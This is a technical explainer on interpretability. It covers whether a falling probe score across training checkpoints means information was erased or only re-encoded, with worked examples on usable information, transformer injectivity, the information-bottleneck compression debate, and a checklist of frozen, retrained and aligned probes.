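# When probe accuracy falls during training: telling erased information from re-encoded information

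## What a probe score measures and what its fall can mean

Probing is a method for finding out what information about an input can be read from a neural network's internal activity. A network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In a language model, each layer produces one such list for every position in the text, roughly one per word or word fragment. The list at a given layer and position is called a representation. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the representation alone, such as a word's part of speech or the kind of animal in a photograph.

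Developers often save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Probing each checkpoint in turn gives a curve of scores over training. The curve usually rises, at least at first. A later fall can have two causes, and the curve looks the same for both. The network may have erased the property, so that no decoder could recover it from the representation at the numerical precision in use. Or the network may have re-encoded the property, so that it is still recoverable but in a changed form that the probe reads less well.

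### How researchers train and score a probe

Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) gave the linear probe its standard form, softmax(Wh + b), where h is the representation, W holds one row of weights per class, and b is a set of offsets. Wh + b gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to lower the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the correct class). The network's own weights stay fixed, which is why Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

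A linear probe can also be fit with ridge regression, which has an exact solution but produces no probabilities. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) used this method and found that word-identity accuracy declined over the training of two language models.

To follow a property through training, a researcher runs the same labelled dataset through each checkpoint and records the activations at a chosen layer. At the first checkpoint, she fits a probe on some of the examples and scores it on the rest. At each later checkpoint, she can fit a new probe or reuse the first one, and the choice matters a good deal, as explained below. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network. If the probe or dataset changes between checkpoints, the change in score reflects this as well as any change in the network.

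In *Probing Across Time*, one of the early studies of this kind, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in masked words, for a million steps and kept about 62 checkpoints. At each checkpoint they trained new linear classifiers to predict linguistic labels from a weighted sum of all the layers, with the weights learned alongside the classifiers. On average, 97% of the improvement in the classifiers' scores came within the first fifth of RoBERTa's training.

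Some other scores in the study did fall. When the model had to choose between "not" and "really" in sentences about opposites, its performance rose quickly, dropped through the rest of the first half of training, and recovered towards the end. But this test scored the model's own word predictions and used no trained classifier, so the drop is evidence about the model's output and doesn't show whether its representation changed.

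Accuracy is the usual score, but it can miss changes in a probe's results when it is already close to 1. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports median linear-probe accuracies of 0.998 at a model's first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at the end. Over the same period, the probe's margin, which measures how far apart it places the two classes, rose from 13.8 to 16.5, then fell to 14.8.

### From accuracy to bits

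Information theory offers a score with better-understood properties. The entropy of a property Y measures how uncertain someone is about Y before looking at anything:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten equally likely classes have about 3.32 bits. Write Z for the representation and H(Y|Z) for the uncertainty that remains once Z is available. The mutual information is the difference:

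I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about the label that an unlimited decoder could obtain from the representation. Ideally, we would track it during training, because a network has erased a property if their mutual information falls from a positive value to zero. But calculating it requires H(Y|Z), which depends on the true probability of each label given each representation, and that is usually impractical to estimate for vectors with thousands of coordinates.

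Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, replace the unknown term with something a researcher can measure. They define usable information as

I_u(Z;Y) = H(Y) − L

where L is the probe's cross-entropy on test data, in bits. The replacement is safe in one direction. Let p(y|z) be the true probability of the label and q(y|z) the probability that the probe assigns. Then the expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

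L = H(Y|Z) + E[KL(p‖q)]

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits one pays for using q where p is correct. It is never negative. So L is at least H(Y|Z), and usable information is at most mutual information. The two are equal only when the probe's probabilities match the true ones. (A finite test set adds noise, so a measured value can still overshoot a little.)

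A lower bound on information is good evidence that a property is present, but a fall in that bound is poor evidence that the property has gone. Suppose a balanced yes-or-no property has usable information of 0.9 bits at one checkpoint and 0.4 bits at a later one. The mutual information at the later checkpoint is between 0.4 and 1 bit, so it may have fallen by more than half, stayed the same, or risen. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) fits a linear probe at each layer of a language model, scores it by cross-entropy, and treats the result as a lower bound on the information available. Belinkov collects passages from older, less careful work in which researchers took low accuracy to mean that the representation did not contain the property.

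Unlike accuracy, cross-entropy penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose a probe is right on 90% of balanced yes-or-no cases. If it always gives its answer a probability of 0.9, its usable information is 0.53 bits. At 0.99, this drops to 0.32 bits, and at 0.999 it is almost zero. An even more confident probe would score below zero. Accuracy is 90% throughout, so usable information can fall because the probe is badly calibrated, even if the network hasn't changed.

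### Usable by whom

Kleinman and colleagues used a small neural network as their decoder, and note that a linear decoder would measure how accessible the information is to a linear reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already generalised the idea to any family of decoders. Call the family V. The V-entropy H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V can reach when predicting Y from Z. (Strictly it is an infimum: members of V may approach the value without reaching it.) V-information is then

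I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z)

where ∅ means that the decoder receives no input. Xu and colleagues require that the family can always ignore its input: for any prediction a member can make, some member makes that same prediction in every case. A linear probe meets the condition by setting W to zero. The requirement guarantees that V-information is never negative.

V-information is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible decoder, and linear usable information if V contains only linear probes. Enlarging V cannot raise the lowest achievable cross-entropy, so for the classifiers discussed here it never reduces V-information. But a very flexible family can overfit a finite sample. Xu and colleagues prove that such a sample gives a reliable estimate of V-information when the family is simple enough, with an error that typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number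 of examples.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) showed that ordinary probing, scored by cross-entropy, estimates V-information, and that the difference between two representations' scores estimates their difference in V-information. The same holds for two checkpoints. If the dataset is fixed, the label entropy H(Y) cancels, so the estimated fall in V-information equals the rise in the probe's test cross-entropy.

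Mutual information and usable information can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text and its encrypted version under RSA, a public-key encryption scheme. With unlimited computation, one could work out either version from the other, so both carry the same mutual information with any label, such as the text's topic. But a realistic language classifier can get much more usable information about the label from the plain text than from the encrypted version, which gives it almost none. Decryption therefore adds usable information without adding mutual information.

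A deeper layer of a network cannot have more mutual information with the label than the input image has, by the data-processing inequality. But Alain and Bengio found that in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of a linear probe fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. The layers had put existing information into a form that a linear classifier could use. Further training could make a property that the network's task does not reward harder for a linear classifier to use, and a linear probe's score would then fall even though no information was lost.

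### A worked example

A toy network gives an exact example. Let a and b be two independent fair bits, and let the property be a XOR b, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. At an early checkpoint, the representation's coordinates are a, b and a XOR b. At a later checkpoint, only a and b remain.

The XOR is a function of a and b, so the mutual information is 1 bit at both checkpoints. At the early checkpoint, a linear probe trained by logistic regression (the two-class version of the softmax probe) puts a large weight on the third coordinate. Its cross-entropy approaches zero as that weight grows, so linear usable information is 1 bit there.

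At the later checkpoint it is exactly 0. The probe assigns a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c to each case, and a higher score means a higher probability of answering 1. The scores of the four equally likely cases obey a constraint:

s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1)

The probe must give low scores to the two cases on the left, where the XOR is 0, and high scores to the two on the right, where it is 1. But both pairs have the same average score, m. The loss for a score s is log(1 + eˢ) on a case that should be 0 and log(1 + e⁻ˢ) on a case that should be 1. Both functions are convex, so replacing every score by m cannot raise the average loss. The average loss is then ½[log(1 + eᵐ) + log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)], which is smallest at m = 0, where it equals log 2, or 1 bit. The best logistic regression therefore has all its weights at zero and gives every case a probability of one half.

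| | Early: a, b, a XOR b | Later: a, b |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the XOR | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Linear usable information (logistic regression) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Best accuracy of a linear threshold | 4 of 4 cases | 3 of 4 cases |

The last row may look odd next to the second. A linear rule that answers 1 whenever a + b exceeds one half is right on three of the four cases and wrong only when both bits are 1. So 75% accuracy is compatible with zero bits, because the rule gives its highest score to the one case it gets wrong, and cross-entropy penalizes that heavily. A decoder that took only the rule's yes-or-no answer and attached calibrated probabilities to it would obtain about 0.31 bits, but it would no longer be a logistic regression. In practice, the accuracy a researcher reports for the later checkpoint would depend on how she fitted the probe, since small imbalances in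 the sample would decide which cases get a predicted probability above one half.

### What could explain a falling score

A drop from one checkpoint to the next leaves at least six explanations open, and several can hold at once.

The probe may be badly fitted, or it may be stale, meaning that the researcher fitted it on an earlier checkpoint and kept using it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, measured the effect of staleness on a model from the OLMo family during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Their probe predicted which item a prompt had paired with a given name. When they fitted it once on the base model and then froze it, its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When they refitted it at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 0.792. About half of the apparent decline therefore came from using an old probe. The rest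 is uncertain too, because the paper also reports a held-out probe with no detected trend on the same series of checkpoints. Refitting tests for staleness, while the remedies for a poor fit are more examples, a fresh choice of regularisation (the penalty on large weights) and repeated runs.

The network may have rotated its representation. After an invertible linear change to the coordinates, a refitted linear probe can recover as much information as before, while a frozen probe may drop to chance. For example, if the toy network's three coordinates are reordered so that the XOR comes first, a probe that still reads the third coordinate now reads b, which matches the XOR half the time. Such changes, known as representational drift, seem to be normal. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) compared the directions that probes rely on at different checkpoints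 of BERT, another masked language model, and found that they kept shifting after the scores had settled.

A researcher can test for rotation by fitting a linear map from the new activations to the old ones and then applying the old probe. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) describes this test on image classifiers that learned one task after another. The map restored most of the lost accuracy on the first task, but the recovery was incomplete for all but one training method. The paper takes the shortfall as a sign of partial loss, but a nonlinear change could equally explain it, since a linear map would also fail to undo that.

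The property may have moved to another layer or position. Probe accuracy at a fixed site can fall even if the same information is now available two layers later. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the gap in accuracy between the best layer and the final layer widened steadily over training, to 0.317, so the measured trend depends on which layer is probed. Probing every layer and the plausible positions at each checkpoint shows whether the property has moved. The weighted sum of layers that Liu and colleagues used is less sensitive to movement between layers, but it does not account for movement between positions.

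The code may have become nonlinear, as in the XOR example. The natural test is a nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, which would easily recover the XOR from a and b. But such probes can succeed too easily. In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues got high scores with them even from a RoBERTa with random weights. Researchers therefore add control tasks, in which the labels are random and a probe can do well only by memorising. They also measure description length, the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations, including the bits required to learn the probe.

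The information may be encoded at too small a scale to read in practice. Suppose c is a third independent bit, and the representation consists of a and a + εc, where ε is very small. A linear probe can recover c by subtracting the first coordinate from the second and dividing by ε. With ε at 0.001, this takes weights of about a thousand, and a penalty on squared weights would be around a million times as large as for weights of one. A standard probe will probably miss the bit, although an unlimited decoder can recover it. Rescaling the activations and relaxing the penalty may reveal it, and so may trying to reconstruct the whole input from the representation. If ε shrinks below the rounding step of the number format, a + εc and a become the same stored number, which erases c.

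That last case is erasure. A failed probe can't establish it, because a better decoder might still succeed. The evidence has to come from checking whether the network's layers can map different inputs to the same representation, and whether reconstruction fails only on the inputs that differ in the property. A causal intervention, in which a researcher changes the activations and watches the output, tests whether the network still uses the property, which is a related but separate question. In the toy network, a later layer could compute the XOR from a and b and act on it even at a checkpoint where linear usable information is zero.

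## When a network can lose information

A network loses information about a property only if it gives the same representation to inputs that differ in that property. This is rare because networks with continuous weights usually give different inputs different representations. Information theory doesn't explain the rarity, because it limits how much a representation can hold but doesn't guarantee that it holds anything.

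### The data-processing inequality

Let Y be the property, X the input, and Z a representation that the network computes from X alone. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

so processing the input cannot add information about the property. The proof splits the information that X and Z jointly carry about Y in two ways:

I(X,Z;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z)

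The term I(Z;Y|X) is what Z adds about Y for someone who already has X. This is zero, because the network computed Z from X. That leaves

I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z)

and the last term is never negative, which proves the inequality. The same term is also the exact size of the loss. It counts the bits about the property that the input would still supply to someone who already had the representation.

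The inequality puts an upper limit on how much information a representation can carry about a property, but no lower limit, so it gives no reason to expect that the property has survived. For example, a network whose weights are all zero satisfies the inequality, even though it gives every input the same representation and loses all information about the input.

It does have consequences for the order of the layers. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, write it as a chain, with T₁ to T_k for the successive layers:

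I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(T_k;Y)

Each layer works only from the one before, so information that is lost at layer 3 cannot come back at layer 4. This is true only if "layer" means everything the network passes forward. In a transformer, attention moves information between positions in the text, so the representation at one position can gain information it lacked a layer earlier. The rule therefore applies only to the representations at all positions taken together.

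Checkpoints don't form such a chain. The network at step 20,000 computes its representation from the text with new weights, not from the representation at step 10,000. I(X;Y) is the ceiling for both representations, but neither limits the other. Suppose a representation is the single number w·a, where a is a fair bit and w is a weight. If w is 1 at the first checkpoint, 0 at the second and 1 at the third, the representation carries 1 bit, then none, then 1 bit again. So a probe's accuracy can dip and recover even if the information really was erased at the bottom of the dip.

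### Why two inputs rarely collide

A map is injective if it sends different inputs to different outputs. When the map from X to Z is injective, X is also a function of Z, so someone with unlimited computation could work out X from Z. The inequality then applies in the other direction as well, so I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Y). A network without randomness can lose information only through collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with the same representation. A collision between two inputs that agree on the property loses no information about that property.

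A very small network shows why collisions are unusual. Let a and b be bits and let the representation be the single number θ₁a + θ₂b. The four possible inputs give 0, θ₁, θ₂ and θ₁ + θ₂. Two of these are equal only if θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 0, θ₁ = θ₂ or θ₁ = −θ₂, and each of these conditions defines a line in the plane of possible weights. A line has no area, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution lie on none of the four lines with probability one, and the representation then identifies both bits.

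Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a similar result for decoder-only transformers, language models in which each position's representation depends only on that position and earlier ones. For any two different prompts, h(θ) is the squared distance between their representations at the last position, as a function of the weights θ. The two representations are identical where h is zero.

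The proof depends on h being real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials, exponentials and tanh are real-analytic, and so are their sums, compositions and quotients, as long as the denominator isn't zero. A transformer is built from such functions. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a line in the plane has no area. The proof therefore only needs one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token (a word or word fragment), one such setting makes the final representation the sum of that token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for it, and a vector for its position. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. So h isn't zero everywhere, and random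 initial weights separate the two prompts with probability one. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the union of finitely many measure-zero sets has measure zero, so random initial weights separate all pairs at once with probability one.

If the initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, gradient descent has zero probability of moving them into a collision in any finite number of steps. One step sends θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. To produce collisions with positive probability, a step would have to map a region of positive volume into the collision set, which has zero volume. The determinant of the step's matrix of derivatives measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volume near each point. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this determinant is real-analytic too, and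 not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a measure-zero set. A step therefore can't collapse a region of positive volume to zero volume, and the weights still have a continuous distribution afterward. The argument holds for any choice of training batches.

The theorem needs quite a few assumptions:

- a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length
- at least one attention head in every block
- real-analytic activation functions, such as tanh or GELU
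- a small positive constant in the denominator of LayerNorm, the step that rescales activations
- random initial weights drawn from a distribution with a density
- gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to every layer and to smooth versions of other optimisers such as Adam. He also lists common practices that fall outside it, including clipping weights or gradients and making updates in low precision. The popular ReLU activation is outside his formal treatment as well. Engineers can also build collisions by hand: two vocabulary items with identical embeddings make any two prompts that differ only in those items collide.

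The largest gap between the theorem and a real model is that computers store numbers with finite precision. A representation in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 coordinates. At 16 bits each, it can take at most 2^65,536 different values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, which gives nearly 17 bits per token, so the possible prompts of around 3,900 tokens already outnumber the possible representations, and some of them must share one. Exact injectivity at 16 bits is therefore impossible for long prompts, though this count is little evidence about ordinary text, because almost all of those prompts are meaningless strings.

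### How far apart the representations are

For ordinary text, the evidence has to come from searching for collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two web-text collections and Python code, and compared the last-position representations of every pair of prompts, around 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none in any model they tested, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama-3.1-8B. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last.

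Random prompts are mostly easy to tell apart, so the researchers also tested harder cases. They took the ten prompts with the closest representations, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. They also rounded the models' weights to 8 and 4 bits and still found none. But this leaves the activations at a higher precision, so it doesn't show what happens when the representation itself is stored at low precision.

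von Strauss tested that directly. He defines the margin m as the smallest distance between the representations of any two prompts in a finite set. If a disturbance moves every representation by less than m/2, no two can meet, since the closest pair would have to cover the whole distance m between them. Rounding each of d coordinates to a grid with step δ moves a coordinate by at most δ/2, and so moves the whole vector by at most √d·δ/2. Rounding is therefore safe whenever

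δ < m/√d

For Llama-3.1-8B, √d is 64, so the step must be smaller than 1/64 of the margin. A larger step doesn't guarantee a collision, because the condition covers the worst case, in which every coordinate moves as far as it can toward one.

He then ran models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families on prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts, and rounded the stored activations without changing the models. At full precision (16 bits here) and at 8 bits, no two prompts had the same representation. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, mainly in the deeper layers. Raw distances between representations tend to grow with depth, largely because the vectors get longer. Relative to the average vector length, the margin stays roughly constant. The relative margin matters here because the rounding grid was scaled to fit the largest activation in each layer.

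von Strauss also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and measured the gap between hard-to-separate prompts at successive checkpoints. He used the distance to the nearest neighbour that only 1% of prompts fell below, divided by the average length of the vectors. It stayed at about 0.2, give or take 0.04, with no trend. In that run, at least, training did not push prompts towards each other. One small model is thin evidence for larger ones, and the measure covers prompts in general, so it could miss a shrinking difference along the one direction that encodes a particular property.

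### Why mutual information cannot tell checkpoints apart

Suppose the prompt X determines a property Y, such as the identity of the prompt's third word. Wherever the theorem applies, the last-position representation determines the prompt and therefore the property. The mutual information between the representation and Y is then H(Y), its largest possible value, at every checkpoint, including the one before training, when the weights are random. If the prompt only makes the property more or less likely, the mutual information is I(X;Y), which is also the same at every checkpoint.

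So true mutual information would stay constant over training, even if a linear probe's accuracy fell from 95% to 60%. Measuring it therefore can't distinguish those two checkpoints, or a trained network from an untrained one.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues assumed that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words-in-context. They called this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so even vectors drawn at random would almost surely never repeat. Under this assumption, applying the data-processing inequality in both directions, as above, shows that BERT's representations of a sentence carry exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that decoder-only models have this property. BERT is a different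 kind of model, in which every position sees the whole sentence.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation. They suggested that researchers study "ease of extraction" instead, though they did not define it themselves. They left the limits of floating-point numbers out of their analysis.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" shows how far an estimate can stray from the true value. In its experiments, neural-network probes predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from either BERT's vectors or fastText's, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. If each BERT vector is unique, it identifies the word, so BERT's vectors must hold at least as much information as fastText's. But the estimates put BERT ahead in only five languages. In Turkish, the probe had 0.36 bits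 of uncertainty left with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The paper attributes this to the finite training set, which made the BERT probe harder to fit. If these had been two checkpoints of one network, the difference would have looked like a loss of 0.13 bits of information.

The gap can be much larger than that. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, distinguishes invertibility on a finite dataset, which he expects practically every language model to have, from invertibility achievable with a realistic amount of computing. With a budget of about 96 hours on a V100 graphics processor, he trained decoders to recover texts of up to 512 tokens from a single last-position representation. They got 5.0% of the tokens right for a transformer trained to predict the next token and 4.7% for an untrained one. Accuracy reached 33.5% when the encoder was also trained for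 reconstruction. None of these representations need have lost any information by the theorem's standard, but the decoders did not recover most of the text from any of them within this budget.

"Erased" in the strict sense is therefore a claim about collisions at a given precision, and it will seldom be true of a language model. To be useful in practice, a verdict has to specify the precision of the stored activations, the family of decoders, and the amount of data used to train them. For example, another researcher can check the claim that "a network with one hidden layer, trained on 100,000 examples, cannot recover this property from 16-bit activations." The claim can also be true at one checkpoint and false at the next, which the diagnosis requires.

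### Where real loss can occur

Networks that break the theorem's assumptions can lose information. The simplest case is a ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, x) and so gives zero for every negative x. A unit with weight w maps the inputs −1 and −2 to zero whenever w is positive. The collisions therefore fill half of the possible weights instead of a thin line, and a randomly drawn weight makes the two inputs collide half the time. *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) gives a version of this example with inputs drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, where half of all inputs produce an output of exactly zero.

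A layer loses the difference between two inputs only if every unit gives the same output for both. With ten such units and random signs, the chance that all ten weights are positive is about one in a thousand. Many networks also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, so a difference that vanishes inside the block may still reach the next one. But training can make units inactive, so inactive ReLUs could explain a fall in probe accuracy between checkpoints.

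Pooling layers replace a group of neighbouring values with one. If max-pooling takes the larger of two numbers, (3, 1) and (1, 3) both become 3, and their order is lost. Across a whole image this may not matter much. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network with two max-pooling layers on handwritten digits. They reduced every activation to its sign and measured the entropy of the resulting patterns over 10,000 images. At all layers and throughout training, the entropy stayed close to ln(10,000), the value for 10,000 distinct patterns, so nearly every image could still be identified from the signs alone.

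A narrow layer has fewer coordinates than the one before it. With continuous inputs, a narrow linear layer must discard some directions. With discrete inputs such as text, it usually loses no information, as the example with θ₁a + θ₂b showed. But it crowds the representations into a smaller space, where rounding can more easily merge them, so narrowness tends to cause loss in combination with limited precision.

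Noise causes information loss when the network itself adds it. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training. Two inputs whose representations differ by much less than the noise become hard for any decoder to tell apart. Researchers usually turn dropout off before recording activations for a probe, which removes this source of loss. Coarse rounding has a similar effect, as in the 4-bit collisions in Llama.

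In the last case, the probe reads a position with limited access to the information. In a decoder-only model, the representation at the fifth token depends only on the first five tokens, so a probe can use it to predict the sixth only to the extent that the text so far makes that token predictable. Models that limit how far back attention can reach similarly restrict access to distant earlier tokens. Training doesn't change these architectural limits, so they can explain a probe score that is always low but not one that falls from checkpoint to checkpoint.

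### The dispute over compression during training

In 2017 there seemed to be direct evidence that networks discard information as they train. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby worked from the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good representation T keeps what the input reveals about the label and drops the rest. Formally, it minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

where β sets the price of losing information about the label. They trained small tanh networks on a yes-or-no task with 4,096 equally likely inputs. To estimate mutual information, they divided each unit's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. At first, the layers' information about the label rose quickly. Then came a much longer phase in which their information about the input fell. They called this compression, attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent (which estimates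 each update from a sample of the data), and believed it was largely why deep networks don't overfit.

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the result with the original code and then changed the activation function to ReLU. The fall disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training. In tanh networks, gradient descent on the full dataset produced about as much compression as stochastic gradient descent. Saxe and colleagues attributed the compression to tanh flattening out at both ends. As weights grow, more activations pile up near −1 and 1, so more of them share a bin.

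One tanh unit and four equally likely input values, −3, −1, 1 and 3, are enough to show the effect. The unit computes tanh(wx), and its weight w grows during training. Identifying the input takes 2 bits.

| Weight w | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = 3 | Information with 30 bins | Information in 32-bit numbers | Exact information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
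| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.291 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.99999 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 10 | 0.999999996 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The binned estimate rises from 1 bit to 2 and then falls back to 1, which looks like a fitting phase followed by compression, even though the unit still separates all four inputs at w = 2. The estimate falls because 0.964 and 0.99999 lie in the same bin. Using 200 bins instead of 30 would separate them.

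Goldfeld and colleagues generalized the argument. If a network has no randomness and its activation function is strictly increasing, like tanh, the true I(X;T) is infinite for continuous inputs and, for almost all weights, equal to H(X) for discrete ones. Training can't change it in either case, so the reported fall had to come from the estimation. When they repeated the original measurement with smaller bins, the curves flattened towards H(X), about 8.3 nats or 12 bits. The binned estimate actually measures clustering, and it falls when representations gather in tight groups because they then occupy fewer bins.

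Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby recognized part of the difficulty. They pointed out that mutual information does not reflect the complexity of a deterministic function, and proposed adding a little noise to fix this. The disagreement is partly about where that noise belongs. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes noise that is part of the network from binning or noise used only in the measurement. In the second case, the result depends on the bin width as well as the network.

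Goldfeld and colleagues therefore added a small random number to the output of every hidden unit, both in training and in use. On handwritten digits, a network with noise of standard deviation 0.05 averaged 50 errors in 10,000, the same as without noise. Mutual information in these noisy networks is finite and can change, and the researchers found real compression in the noisy version of the 2017 network. At the fifth layer, information about the input rose until about epoch 28 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It began to fall around epoch 80, as inputs of the same class drew together into clusters and the noise made them hard to distinguish. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the weights from saturating the units, the clusters didn't form and the compression almost disappeared. Test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty, which counts against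 the idea that networks need compression to generalise.

Some questions about compression remain open. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites later work by Noshad and Hero, who used a different estimator and reported a compression phase in both fully connected and convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits. If those networks were deterministic, the argument about bins would also apply to that estimator's resolution. Saxe and colleagues also found selective compression: when only some of the inputs mattered for the task, the measured information about the irrelevant inputs fell during training, even as information about the input as a whole increased. These measurements again assume some noise, because without it the information would not be finite.

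Clustering can lower a probe's score without any loss of information. Suppose the task depends only on the sign of x, and a researcher probes for whether the input was 1 or 3. The two outputs are 0.19 apart at w = 0.1 but only 0.036 apart at w = 2. The latter is the small-scale encoding described earlier, which a standard probe tends to miss. By w = 10 the difference is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, and 32-bit numbers store both outputs as exactly 1. This erases the property at 32 bits, although 64-bit numbers would still preserve it.

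## Checking that the decline is in the representation

Before attributing a decline in accuracy to the network, a researcher should rule out problems with the probe and the dataset. The table below lists checks in a sensible order. They need only the saved checkpoints and the labelled data.

| Check | Symptom it catches |
|---|---|
| Retrain the probe at every checkpoint | The old probe's score falls but a new probe's doesn't |
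| Map the later representation linearly onto the earlier one and apply the old probe | The old probe recovers after the mapping |
| Probe every layer and plausible position | The score falls at one site and holds or rises at another |
| Standardise the activations and retune the penalty on large weights | The size of the fall depends on the penalty |
| Vary the number of labelled examples | The later score is still climbing when the labels run out |
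| Report cross-entropy beside accuracy | One moves and the other doesn't |
| Repeat with several seeds and work out the right floor | The fall is within the spread between seeds, or the score was never far above the floor |

### Frozen, retrained and aligned probes

A frozen probe, fitted once and then reused, shows whether the old rule still works, which matters to anyone using it to monitor a network during training. But it's a poor guide to what the representation contains, because reordering the coordinates can ruin its score, as in the toy network. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in sequence. The tasks share one representation, and each has its own output layer. Reordering the representation's coordinates would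 make those output layers useless.

A retrained probe, fitted anew at each checkpoint, shows whether any linear rule works. It estimates the linear usable information at that checkpoint.

An aligned probe is a frozen probe with a linear correction for representational drift. The researcher runs the same inputs through both checkpoints and finds the matrix A and offset c that minimise the average of

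‖A h_new + c − h_old‖²

She then applies the old probe to A h_new + c. If the old probe computes W h + b, the aligned one computes

W(A h_new + c) + b = (WA) h_new + (Wc + b)

which is another linear probe on the new representation. Gu, Shim and Shkurti (2023), in *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection*, use this step to show that classes which were linearly separable in the old representation remain so in the new one if such a map exists.

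An aligned probe therefore can't have a lower expected cross-entropy than the best linear probe at the later checkpoint. Alignment is still worth running because, if the aligned probe works, the quantity that the old probe computed is still present in the representation, up to a linear change of coordinates. Fitting the map requires only inputs, not labels. When labels are scarce, an aligned probe can outscore a retrained one, which shows that the retrained probe is badly fitted.

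Least squares fits each coordinate of h_old separately. Regressing the old probe's scores directly on the new activations therefore gives the same result as mapping the whole representation and then applying the old probe, and it takes less computation. In a representation with 4,096 coordinates, each regression fits 4,097 parameters. With only 4,000 inputs, the map can reproduce the old activations exactly and still fail on new inputs, so the researcher should fit it on many more inputs than coordinates and score it on held-out inputs.

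The three scores together narrow down the explanation. "Low" here means well below the score at the earlier checkpoint.

| Frozen | Retrained | Aligned | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | No decline at this layer and position |
| Low | High | High | Drift: the old code survives up to a linear change of coordinates |
| Low | High | Low | The property is still linearly readable, but from different features |
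| High or low | Low | High | The retrained probe is badly fitted, since a good linear probe exists |
| Low | Low | Low | Linear readability has probably fallen at this layer and position |

As an example of the third row, suppose an early network separates cats from cars by texture, and the old probe reads texture. Later training removes texture from the representation and adds shape. A new probe can use shape to tell the classes apart, but a linear map can recover the texture score from shape only to the extent that the two are correlated.

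### Where the property sits and at what scale

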